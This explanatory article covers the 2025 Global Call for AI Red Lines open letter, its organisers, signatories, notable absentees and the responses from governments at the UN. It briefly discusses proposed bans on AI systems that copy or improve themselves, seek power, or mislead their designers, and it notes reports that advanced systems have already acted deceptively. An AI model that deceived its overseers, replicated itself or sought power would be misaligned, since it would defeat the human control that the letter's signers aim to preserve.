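# Who signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, and who did not

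## The letter and how its signatures were gathered, up to September 2025

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is an open letter on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Three research and policy groups released it on 22 September 2025, at the start of the week when world leaders meet in New York for the UN General Assembly. More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed it by then. They asked governments to agree internationally on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and to make sure the lines are operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

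The text is under 200 words long. Its signatories say that AI "could soon far surpass human capabilities" and worsen dangers such as engineered pandemics, disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations. They say that some advanced systems have already behaved in deceptive and harmful ways, and that people are still giving such systems more freedom to act. They cite many experts who warn that meaningful human control will become harder to exert in the coming years. The signatories say any agreement should build on existing international frameworks and AI companies' voluntary promises, so that every provider of advanced AI is held to the same thresholds.

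In the FAQ on the campaign's site, the organisers define a red line as a specific, internationally agreed prohibition on something "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". It can cover a use (what people do with AI) or a behaviour (what an AI system itself does). Their first example for uses is that no state may delegate the authority to launch nuclear weapons to an AI system, a principle the American and Chinese heads of state had already accepted in 2024. One of the behaviours they would ban is self-replication, so nobody could develop or deploy a system able to copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation.

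Who has to comply with a red line depends on whether it covers a use or a behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer published on the OECD's AI policy blog on the day of the launch, uses impersonation as an example. Under a ban on the use, a system may be able to mimic a person's voice, but nobody may direct it to do so. A ban on the behaviour requires the developer to build a system that never claims to be human, even when instructed to, and to demonstrate this before release. The explainer says that developers of current large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within such lines, and concludes that they would then have to change their designs. It also says that some lines will be easier to draft than others, because copying is an identifiable event, whereas "power-seeking" might describe a system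 that gathers computing power for a harmless task.

It is not entirely clear how much the organisers expected by the end of 2026, because the letter asks for much more than their FAQ does. The letter calls for an agreement already in operation, with enforcement. In the FAQ, the organisers describe a more modest outcome, either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by ministers of willing states that launches negotiations for a binding treaty. News coverage tended towards the stronger reading. PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025) said the letter demanded an internationally binding agreement, though the letter does not use the word "binding".

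The first of the three organisers, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), is a non-profit in Paris that advises on policy and does technical research on major AI risks. The second, The Future Society, is a non-profit dating from 2014 that advises policymakers in the United States, the EU and elsewhere. The third, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), is a research centre at UC Berkeley that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded to study how to make AI systems follow human preferences. Twenty partner organisations worked with them, according to the launch press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The idea came from CeSIA, which was then less than two years old. CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a funding proposal from the end of 2025, names the group's executive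 director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, as the initiator and co-lead. The campaign's site lists him and Niki Iliadis of The Future Society as lead organisers.

Maria Ressa, the journalist and 2021 Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the letter on the morning of 22 September at a high-level meeting of the UN General Assembly. According to the United Nations, the meeting commemorated the organisation's eightieth anniversary with speeches by UN officials and heads of state and government. Ressa was therefore addressing the people the signatories wanted to reach, though the campaign itself remained a civil-society initiative.

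### Two earlier statements

Many of the scientists who signed in 2025 had signed earlier warnings about AI. The organisers drew especially on two groups of signers.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023, is a single sentence. It says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and puts that risk in the same class as nuclear war and pandemics. The heads of three leading AI companies signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field.

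The statement was deliberately brief. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told *Fortune* that a longer text can bury its main message and that "people might object to small details". Two months earlier, Altman had refused to sign a longer letter that called for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful systems, and had complained that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought the lack of detail was a large part of the attraction for company heads, since the sentence played up the power of their technology and avoided any concrete step that might limit their options. That is a journalist's reading of their motives, and the executives may simply have believed the sentence. But it contains no ban, deadline or call for enforcement, so signing it committed them to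 no specific policy.

The second statement was much more specific. On 10 and 11 March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series on reducing the risks of AI. The Safe AI Forum of the American research group FAR.AI hosted the meeting with the Beijing Academy of AI. FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says that the scientists discussed technical and governance questions on the first day and produced a joint text. On the second day they took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the hosts report that the officials were enthusiastic. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that the signers included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

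The text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), names five red lines and calls the list non-exhaustive:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should have the capacity to duplicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve the step and help to carry it out. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying.
- **Power seeking.** No system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
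- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely, or able, to cross any of the other four lines.

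The scientists also described how governments might enforce the list. States would register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. A country would keep its access to global markets only if an international audit found its rules up to standard. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines.

All five lines concern what AI systems do or are able to do. The organisers of the Global Call adopted the line on self-replication in their FAQ and credited the Chinese and American scientists, but weakened it slightly. The Beijing text requires both human approval and human assistance, while the FAQ requires only authorisation, and only for *significant* self-improvement. A system that upgraded itself unaided after one person approved it would therefore cross the Beijing line but might not cross the FAQ's. The organisers also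 added bans on uses, such as mass surveillance and social scoring, which matter to human-rights groups and to politicians who may have no view on whether an AI system could seek power.

### Leaving out "extinction"

CeSIA had been working on red lines since at least October 2024, when it held a pilot workshop with the leaders of ten organisations and staff from companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The workshop was about aligning the companies' different risk thresholds. Segerie gave three reasons for choosing red lines over other policies. First, rival states can accept them because both sides want to avoid the worst outcomes, as with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty during the Cold War. Second, research institutes and advocacy groups supported the idea more widely than any other. Third, most AI companies had already promised, at a summit in Seoul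 in 2024, to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

Collecting the signatures took longer than anyone on the team had planned. Some thought they could finish within ten days of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Segerie had allowed more time, but later wrote that even his estimate was off by an order of magnitude.

The letter does not mention extinction, although Hinton, Bengio and other signatories had signed a one-sentence statement about it in 2023. When a reader expressed disappointment about this on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, Segerie, one of the organisers, replied that the team had "hesitated a lot". He said they dropped the word because most of the heads of state and organisations would not have signed a letter that included it. The team wrote instead about the difficulty of keeping meaningful human control. Segerie regarded losing that control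 as the precursor to most of the worst scenarios, including extinction, and said that advisers and early signatories had found it a more concrete idea for policymakers and the public.

Segerie's claim that the word "extinction" would have driven signers away deserves considerable weight because he was in the conversations and his critics were not, but he gave no figures. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, had signed the 2023 statement, whose only sentence contains the word, but Segerie claimed only that it would have put off most former heads of state. The 2023 statement offers little guidance about organisations because its listed signers are individuals. An organisation usually needs approval from its board or members to endorse a text, and it seems plausible that a word that sounds like science fiction would have made approval harder to get.

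Another reader argued that the most important red line would be one on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people as far as people surpass animals, because bans on particular weapons or on self-replication might do little to hold such a system back. The reader asked whether the organisers had kept the subject out of their examples to get the signatures, and whether its absence would strengthen the impression that serious people do not discuss it. Segerie replied that one also wants a line on the precursors of such a system, and that the line on self-improvement was there for this reason. The reader objected that AI companies already use AI to write code and run evaluations for the next generation of models, so a ban would have to set a limit on automation, and that a human who merely approves the machine's decisions without scrutiny might not slow anything down.

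The reader's second objection seems stronger. The letter does state in its second sentence that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, and Segerie later cited this as evidence that the organisers had not hidden the issue. Neither the letter nor the FAQ specifies where a red line on self-improvement would fall.

### What a signature commits a person to

The organisers left specific red lines out of the letter for much the same reason. Segerie wrote that including even one would have been "likely suicidal for the whole project", and that the core team itself could not agree on wording. He thought some of the drafts were worse than nothing. The FAQ gives examples, with a note that the campaign endorses none of them in particular and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions together. There were eight examples soon after the launch. By July 2026 the organisers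 had added two, on children's safety and large-scale persuasion, which the first signatories could not have read before signing.

A LessWrong user called habryka objected that the examples in the FAQ were ordinary targets for regulation rather than red lines, which habryka defined as clear thresholds whose crossing sets off drastic action. The user made up three bad red lines in the same style, including a ban on AI systems that take water from communities short of it, and could find no principle by which the campaign would exclude them. As a result, habryka expected people to believe they had signed very different things, leading to "confusion and conflict in the future". Segerie answered that thresholds can be arbitrary and still useful. He said regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft settle on a figure, such as a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the exact figure matters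 less to safety than having one. He conceded that the negotiations might be painful, but said the FAQ makes it "pretty clear what people are signing on for".

That last reply is hard to reconcile with the FAQ, which opens with a warning that its answers may not capture every signatory's views. A signature commits a person to the letter's statements that the dangers are serious and that governments should agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026.

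The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims about the abilities of current AI, signed despite reservations about the text. He wrote in *AI red lines* that he could not fully endorse the word "soon" and that he had "a different take on what precisely current models are doing". He signed because he thought the world had "let too much slide".

The campaign's site invites only individuals and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" to sign, using a form. The organisers review each submission before publishing it and send an email to verify it, which can take up to 48 hours. They do not define significant standing, so they decide who qualifies. The Center for AI Safety also verified its signatories in 2023 by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. These checks guard against forged names. The number of signatures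 is still a poor measure of public support, because the organisers sought signatures from eminent people and established groups.

Individuals and organisations sign separately. Edetaen Ojo, who runs the press-freedom group Media Rights Agenda, signed for himself and for the group, according to Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins Global Call for International Agreement to Check ‘Unprecedented Dangers’*. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed as an individual, so his signature does not commit the company.

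## Who signed, at the launch and by mid-2026

The Global Call's organisers have given signature totals twice, in the launch press release and on the home page as it stood in July 2026. All the figures rose in between, although the two figures for prize winners count different things.

| | Launch list, September 2025 | 2026 list, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200+ | 300+ |
| Organisations | 70+ | 90+ |
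| Former heads of state or ministers | 9 | 11 |
| Prize winners | 10 Nobel laureates | 15 Nobel Prize and Turing Award recipients |

The categories overlap. Juan Manuel Santos, for example, is both a former president of Colombia and a Nobel laureate.

The home page shows about 65 of the individuals, with portraits. The rest are on a separate page, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, which brought the total to more than 600 names by May 2026. That page lists about 230 people under "Initial Signatories" and a longer group under "All Signatories". The 65 and the initial group add up to nearly 300, so the organisers' count of "prominent figures" probably leaves out most of the longer group. If "initial" means that these people signed by the launch, the number of prominent signers may have grown much less than the table suggests, since "more than 200" could have meant nearly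 300 from the start.

Most of the later growth seems to have come from less eminent people. The University of Pisa's *Global appeal at the UN to set limits on AI*, an undated notice from after the launch, reported more than 300 additional endorsements. The longer list includes many professors and company managers, but also students, schoolteachers and two Catholic priests, and at least one person appears twice. The organisers appear to have applied their test of "significant standing" loosely.

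### The fifteen prize winners

Nine people on the 2026 list have won a Nobel Prize themselves:

- **Physics:** Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield and Giorgio Parisi
- **Economics:** Joseph Stiglitz, Daron Acemoglu and Oliver Hart
- **Chemistry:** Jennifer Doudna, who helped to develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9
- **Peace:** Santos and Maria Ressa

Hinton also holds the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Yoshua Bengio, Joseph Sifakis and Andrew Yao hold it too, and they bring the total to twelve people.

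The organisers reach fifteen by adding three people who led or helped lead organisations that won the peace prize. Ahmet Üzümcü was director general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) when it won in 2013. Jean Jouzel was a vice-chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which shared the 2007 prize, and Riccardo Valentini sat on its board. The organisers explain this beside each man's portrait, but a reader who sees only the total would probably assume all fifteen had won prizes themselves.

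The count rose from ten to fifteen mostly because the later figure includes Turing Award winners. Soon after the launch, the University of Pisa counted ten Nobel laureates and four Turing winners. Hinton is in both groups, so that makes thirteen people, and the increase on the same basis is two. The ten Nobel laureates at the launch were probably the nine above and Üzümcü, which would make Jouzel and Valentini the two additions. The organisers have not published a breakdown that would settle this.

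They also seem to have overlooked Andrew Barto, an emeritus professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding its successes). He appears in the longer group without mention of the prize. Including him, thirteen signers hold one of the two prizes in their own right.

Only some of the thirteen are authorities on AI. Hinton, Hopfield, Bengio and Barto won their prizes for work that underlies modern machine learning. Doudna's expertise is relevant to engineered pandemics, one of the dangers in the letter. The economists' signatures show that eminent people outside the field take the matter seriously, but are weaker evidence that the letter's claims about future AI systems are right.

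### Politicians, in and out of office

Four of the signers once led a country. Mary Robinson was president of Ireland, Santos of Colombia and Francisco Sagasti of Peru, and Enrico Letta was prime minister of Italy.

Another six are former ministers:

- Yanis Varoufakis, finance minister of Greece
- Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador
- Gustavo Béliz, a minister in Argentina
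- Maria João Rodrigues, employment minister of Portugal
- Maria Chiara Carrozza, education and research minister of Italy
- Brice Lalonde, environment minister of France

That makes ten, one short of the organisers' count of eleven. The eleventh might be Saša Zelenika, a former deputy minister of science in Croatia and an initial signatory, but the organisers do not say whom they include.

Sagasti may have joined after the launch. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* counted only two former heads of state at the time, Santos and Robinson. Jackson (2025), in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late*, listed the countries of the former presidents and ministers as Italy, Colombia, Ireland, Taiwan, Argentina and Greece, but not Peru, Portugal or France. Jackson's list is probably incomplete, because without Sagasti, Rodrigues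 and Lalonde only seven of the ten known names remain, and the organisers counted nine at the launch.

Several headlines called the signers "world leaders", including Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) and The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*. The Hans India article itself referred to "former world leaders". Even Marcus, who signed the letter, described it as the work of "200 world leaders". The organisers list no serving president or prime minister, so the phrase fits at most the four signers who used to lead a country. Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* (2025) was more accurate with "leaders in science and politics".

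The signers who held political office at the time were mostly legislators. *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders in call* (Armangau, 2025) named two members of the European Parliament at the launch. Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist, had steered the EU's AI Act through the parliament as co-rapporteur, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, had followed it for his political group as shadow rapporteur. (The article also listed Robinson as the current UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, a post she left in 2002.) A third member, Michael McNamara, is among the initial signatories. Five more are listed at the very end of the longer group, so they probably signed late: Anna Strolenberg, Reinier van Lanschot, Matthias Ecke, David Cormand and Christophe Gomart. Gomart, a French Republican, is the only one of the eight from the centre-right.

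Outside the European Parliament, the best-known legislators are:

- Scott Wiener, a California state senator who wrote AI safety legislation there
- Anna Ascani, a vice-president of Italy's Chamber of Deputies
- Lord Clement-Jones, a technology spokesperson in the UK House of Lords
- Baroness Kidron, also in the Lords, who founded the children's digital-rights group 5Rights

A smaller number worked for governments without holding elected office. Adetola Salau was a special adviser to Nigeria's education minister, and Eugenio Garcia was the Brazilian foreign ministry's tech ambassador. Like the legislators' signatures, theirs do not bind their governments, but people in such posts can raise the idea with ministers directly.

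Some signers had experience of writing or administering international rules. Üzümcü's organisation enforces a worldwide ban on chemical weapons, and he signed to prevent "serious and potentially irreversible damages to humanity". Csaba Kőrösi, a former president of the UN General Assembly, expected people to meet an intelligence higher than their own within a few years and thought regulation was far from ready for it. Matthias Samwald and Marta Ziosi, both initial signatories, helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These signers probably know better than most of the laureates how hard it is to write a prohibition that inspectors can apply.

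### Scientists, critics and public figures

The AI scientists are the least surprising signatories. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell had been warning about advanced AI for years. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also signed, as did Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Max Tegmark of MIT, who is president of the Future of Life Institute. Bengio said he signed because the race towards "ever more capable and autonomous AI systems" required international collaboration. Russell wrote that highly capable AI could be the most significant event in human history, and that the world powers must "ensure it is not the last".

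Russell founded one of the three organising groups, so he is not an independent endorser. Neither are four others among the 65 people on the home page: Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, Niki Iliadis, Mark Nitzberg and Nicolas Miailhe, who each founded, lead or work for one of the groups.

The Chinese signers are fewer but senior. Yao is a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, and Xue Lan is dean of its Schwarzman College. Yi Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Jie Tang, the founder of the AI company Z.ai, are among the initial signatories but are not listed on the home page. Transformer noted that Zhang and Huang had also signed the 2024 Beijing statement. The commitments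 in that statement were more specific than those in the Global Call.

Yi Zeng's comment is the only one on the home page that asks something of AI systems as well as people. He wanted "unity of knowing and acting, both from human and from AI", which seems to mean that an AI system should follow the limits it has learned. Russell and Bengio wrote only about what governments should do.

Two of the academics, Gary Marcus and Kate Crawford, are better known for criticising the AI industry than for warning that its products might escape control. Marcus signed despite his doubts about the letter's timescale. Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, studies the social and environmental harms of AI. She is also a senior principal researcher at Microsoft's research arm, so she could be listed with the company staff instead. She gave no reason on the home page for signing, and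 her signature doesn't show that she shares Russell's fears. The letter also covers disinformation, unemployment and human rights violations, any of which could have been reason enough for her to sign.

Ressa warned of engineered pandemics, human rights violations and "epistemic chaos", in which people can no longer tell what is true. She also argued that when a threat crosses borders and cannot be undone, cooperation is the rational way for a state to pursue its own interests.

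The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote that people have usually learned to handle powerful tools by making mistakes with them, but may not get the chance with AI because it is "the first technology that can make decisions by itself". The actor and writer Stephen Fry is the best-known signer with no professional connection to the subject. Transformer found his presence "slightly incongruous", which seems fair, although a famous actor is useful to a campaign that wants press coverage.

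Italy is well represented for a country with no leading AI company. Parisi, Letta, Carrozza, Valentini, Benifei and Ascani are on the call's home page, and Guido Scorza, a board member of the Italian data protection authority, is among the initial signatories. One explanation is that the organisers had someone working on Italian signatures. In the call's published credits, they thank Delfina Belli for collecting the key Italian names.

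### Staff of AI companies

The organisers name five senior people at companies that build frontier AI:

| Name | Post given by the organisers | Signed by the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | Co-founder, OpenAI | Yes |
| Jakub Pachocki | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Unclear, probably later |
| Jason Clinton | Chief information security officer, Anthropic | Yes |
| Ian Goodfellow | Principal scientist, Google DeepMind | Yes |
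| Peter Norvig | Director of engineering, Google | Very probably |

The launch press release names Zaremba, Clinton and Goodfellow. On launch day, Armangau mentioned "Google's director of engineering" among the signers without naming the person, but the description matches Norvig's position. Nobody seems to have mentioned Pachocki at the time. As a chief scientist, he directs his company's research, so the organisers would have had strong reason to name him in the press release if he had already signed.

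That role arguably makes Pachocki's signature the most significant of the five. Goodfellow invented generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing synthetic images. Clinton is responsible for protecting Anthropic's systems, including against theft of its models.

Many more employees signed without appearing on the home page. A count of the full list, including the five above, gives about 30 people at Google and Google DeepMind, nine at Anthropic, six at OpenAI, a handful at Microsoft and one software engineer at Meta. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) had already reported signers from Microsoft and the three best-known developers. Jackson also named xAI, probably referring to Hendrycks, who advises the company.

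Many of these people work on safety. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger leads a team that stress-tests the company's methods for keeping models to their intended goals. Zachary Kenton leads a Google DeepMind team on overseeing advanced systems, and Dan Mossing leads OpenAI's work on understanding how its models work internally. But the Google signatories also include ordinary software engineers, a product manager and a cyber forensics consultant.

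The large number of Google signatories may reflect who did the asking more than opinion inside the company. In the credits, the organisers thank Goodfellow and his colleague Tom Schaul, along with Fabien Roger of Anthropic, for helping to find other signatories. Google also employs far more people than the other two. A few dozen names are a tiny share of the staff, and there is no way to know how many employees declined to sign or never heard of the letter.

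The organisers print an employer beside most names but do not say whether anyone signed in a personal capacity. It seems safest to assume that all the company staff did, because they used the form for individuals and none of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or Meta is on the separate list of organisations. Signing a public demand for enforceable bans as "chief scientist, OpenAI" still carries some professional risk, and the organisers thanked the early signers for their courage.

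### The organisations

By July 2026 the list of organisations had 101 entries, or 100 after removing a duplicate entry for a Bangladeshi media network. The organisations vary widely in size and purpose.

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| AI safety research and advocacy | Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, PauseAI, Encode, The Midas Project |
| Local and student safety groups | AI Safety Vietnam, Safe AI Lausanne, AI Safety Initiative at Georgia Tech |
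| Digital-rights and civic groups in Africa | Paradigm Initiative, Centre for Information Technology and Development, Gambia Participates |
| Media and rights groups in Asia | Bangladesh NGOs Network for Radio and Communication, Center for Media Research – Nepal, Manushya Foundation |
| Latin American groups | Fundación Gabo, Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet, C Minds |
| Chinese institutes | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, Shanghai AI Research Institute |
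| Think tanks | Demos, Foundation for European Progressive Studies, Centre for Future Generations |
| Businesses and trade bodies | Z.ai, Affinidi, VerifyWise, TIC Council |

By a rough count, safety groups and their close allies make up about a third of the total. Several are small, and at least two are student societies. Their support was predictable, since many exist to campaign for this kind of rule. The support of African and Asian groups is more informative. Paradigm Initiative, for instance, works on digital rights in Africa, usually on surveillance and internet access. A ban on mass surveillance may be the main attraction for such a group, though the letter contains no promise of one.

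Some signers might also benefit commercially, though that does not make their support insincere. The TIC Council, for example, represents companies that test, inspect and certify products, and its members could get work from any agreement that required independent audits of AI systems.

Z.ai, which develops the GLM language models, signed as a company, something none of the large American developers had done. The first sixty or so organisations are listed in nearly alphabetical order and the later ones are not. Z.ai comes soon after that break, so it probably signed around the time of the launch. Its founder, Tang, is also an initial signatory. By signing, Z.ai endorsed limits on its own products, at least in principle. Taiwan AI Labs & Foundation is on the same list as Z.ai and the three institutes from mainland China.

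Few of the organisations seem to have explained at any length why they signed. AI Safety Türkiye did, in *Global Call for Red Lines*. It wrote that dialogue between countries and binding rules are essential where AI could do the greatest harm, and that the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons prove that states can cooperate on global risks. It called red lines the most urgent and feasible step. These arguments are close to those in the organisers' FAQ, so the post is better evidence that the group agreed with the campaign than that it had a separate Turkish concern. Like much of the press, the group also read the letter as a call for "binding" rules.

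The totals for people and organisations are related, because some people signed alongside organisations they belong to. Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety both signed, as did Huang and the Beijing Academy, Yi Zeng and his institute, and Tang and Z.ai. The list of organisations may also have gaps. Media Rights Agenda was missing from it in mid-2026, although Edetaen Ojo, who is listed among the individuals, signed for the group as well as for himself.

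## Who was absent at the launch, and what the breadth of support showed

None of the people who run the leading Western AI companies signed the Global Call. Transformer noted at the launch that chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were missing, although senior staff at all three companies had signed. Jackson also noted the absence of Elon Musk, who runs xAI. All four had signed a warning in 2023: Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement, and Musk signed the letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The Global Call's full list of individual signatories still included none of them in May 2026.

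Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time of the launch, are not on the list either. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and journalists often call the three the "godfathers of AI". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* therefore reported only two of the three as signers. LeCun's absence is not surprising, because he has long argued that fears of AI escaping human control are exaggerated. Jie Tang of Z.ai is the closest to an exception among the heads of companies that build large models.

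### Did binding rules put the chief executives off?

According to Jackson, the "crucial difference" from the 2023 letters is that the Global Call's signatories want binding regulation. AI companies usually resist outside oversight because they believe their growth depends on being free to innovate. Jackson wrote that OpenAI, Meta and Google had pushed back against governments' attempts to manage them, while making voluntary commitments that help them look responsible. The article also cites research that found companies keep such promises only about 52% of the time.

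This is plausible, but it is the reporter's inference. Jackson quoted no executive, and none of the absentees seems to have given a public reason for not signing. The organisers may not have asked all of them.

The explanation fits Amodei least well. Jackson did not include Anthropic among the companies that had resisted regulation, and in the week of the launch Anthropic was supporting SB 53, a California AI safety bill then awaiting the governor's signature. Chow (2025), in *The UN’s AI warnings grow louder*, wrote that the bill would protect whistleblowers and require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents. Those are legal duties, so Amodei presumably did not object to binding rules as such. He may still have objected to red lines. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, whereas a red line would forbid some systems or uses outright in every country that agreed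 to it, and in September 2025 nobody had drafted the wording.

Musk is also an awkward case, because the pause he endorsed in 2023 would have been a more drastic step for the companies than anything in the Global Call. But he had not yet announced xAI when he signed the pause letter, so he had less to lose from it.

By July 2026 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each proposed some form of outside oversight, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block a model's release. This suggests they were not firmly opposed to binding rules, although they may have changed their minds in the ten months after the launch.

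Politics may also have mattered. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, criticised many international efforts on AI for promoting "burdensome regulations". A chief executive who signed the Global Call two months later would have been publicly at odds with the White House. On 25 September the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual forum for governments, companies and civil society. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Meta used the launch to encourage other countries to follow the American plan. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who is not on the list of signatories either, spoke there about private investment and the gap in AI capacity between rich and poor countries.

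Jackson's explanation may be right for some of the absentees, but there is little direct evidence for it. Several may simply have seen no advantage in signing.

### No serving heads of state or government

As of May 2026, the full list included no serving president or prime minister and no member of the US Congress. Besides the legislators and advisers at the top of the list, Global Call for AI Red Lines names Jan Riise, a member of the Swedish parliament, as well as a judge on Senegal's supreme court and a policy officer at the European Commission.

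We can infer less from the absence of serving leaders than from the absence of chief executives. The signatories were addressing governments, so a prime minister who signed would partly have been petitioning their own government. The form on the campaign's site also has options only for individuals and organisations. A government that liked the idea would more likely show its support in a speech, a vote or a negotiation, and governments had a chance to do so two days after the launch.

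### The American and Chinese speeches

On 24 September 2025 the UN Security Council held a three-hour debate on AI, chaired by President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea. Bengio, one of two scientists who briefed the Council, told members about the Global Call, according to the UN transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). He said that countries may not trust each other, so any agreement would have to be verifiable, and that the technology for checking compliance still needs work.

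China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, supported a central role for the UN in governing AI. He wanted AI to remain under human control and said that states should prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. He also criticized countries that put up "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives much the same account and calls the UN the "main channel" for governance, but it leaves out the line about fences.

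Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke next. He said the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* (2025) also reported. He listed "so-called existential risk", social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations, and argued that too much regulation would concentrate power and make tyrannical uses of AI more likely. He offered allies American technology to buy and build on instead of global rules.

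Kratsios did not mention the Global Call, and its organisers do not propose quite what he rejected. The FAQ of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says that no single global authority exists for AI and that national governments would do much of the enforcing, through licences, audits and penalties. Kratsios spoke favourably of "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", which might leave room for an agreement between a few governments. But the organisers also want an independent body to oversee any treaty, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it is hard to see how the administration could have accepted that.

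The think tank's analysts suggest that both governments were pursuing an advantage. They think the Trump administration sees global governance as an obstacle to innovation and to the spread of American values, and would rather set standards in practice by exporting American systems. China, in their view, sees the UN as a place to reduce the American lead and win goodwill among developing countries. If so, Ma's support for the UN is not necessarily support for strict limits on AI. The article does not mention that Laura Caroli, one of its two analysts, is an initial signatory of the Global Call. Her account of the two governments' motives still seems fair, and it does not flatter China, even though China was more sympathetic to her cause.

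CSIS described the United States as alone in pushing back. Segerie was more optimistic, and wrote that almost all members of the Security Council favoured "AI regulation or setting red lines". That wording includes members that favoured regulation but not red lines. Several governments asked for something close to a red line. Pakistan's defence minister wanted a ban on applications without meaningful human control, and Panama's foreign minister rejected systems that make lethal decisions without people. Others were vaguer. David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, said that the only way forward was "resilience", by which he meant learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society. Russia's representative doubted that the Security Council was the right place to discuss AI at all, partly on the grounds that Western states have too many seats on it.

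Segerie also described the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, as opening the debate with a call for red lines. Guterres did not use the term in his speech, but he asked for a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons without human control, to be concluded by 2026, and for people to make any decision on the use of nuclear weapons. Both demands match examples in the organisers' FAQ.

The governments agreed mostly about weapons. Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that many speakers called for formal measures on military AI. Support for those measures does not show whether the same governments would forbid companies to build systems that can copy or improve themselves, the kind of ban that matters most to many of the scientists who signed.

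The following day the organisers were due to present the Global Call at AI Safety Connect, an event at UN headquarters about what red lines should look like. The panellists included policymakers from Finland, Singapore and India, and participants from AI safety institutes in China and Canada. No American official spoke. Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the event and signed the Global Call, told Axios he wished the US government would be "more publicly supportive".

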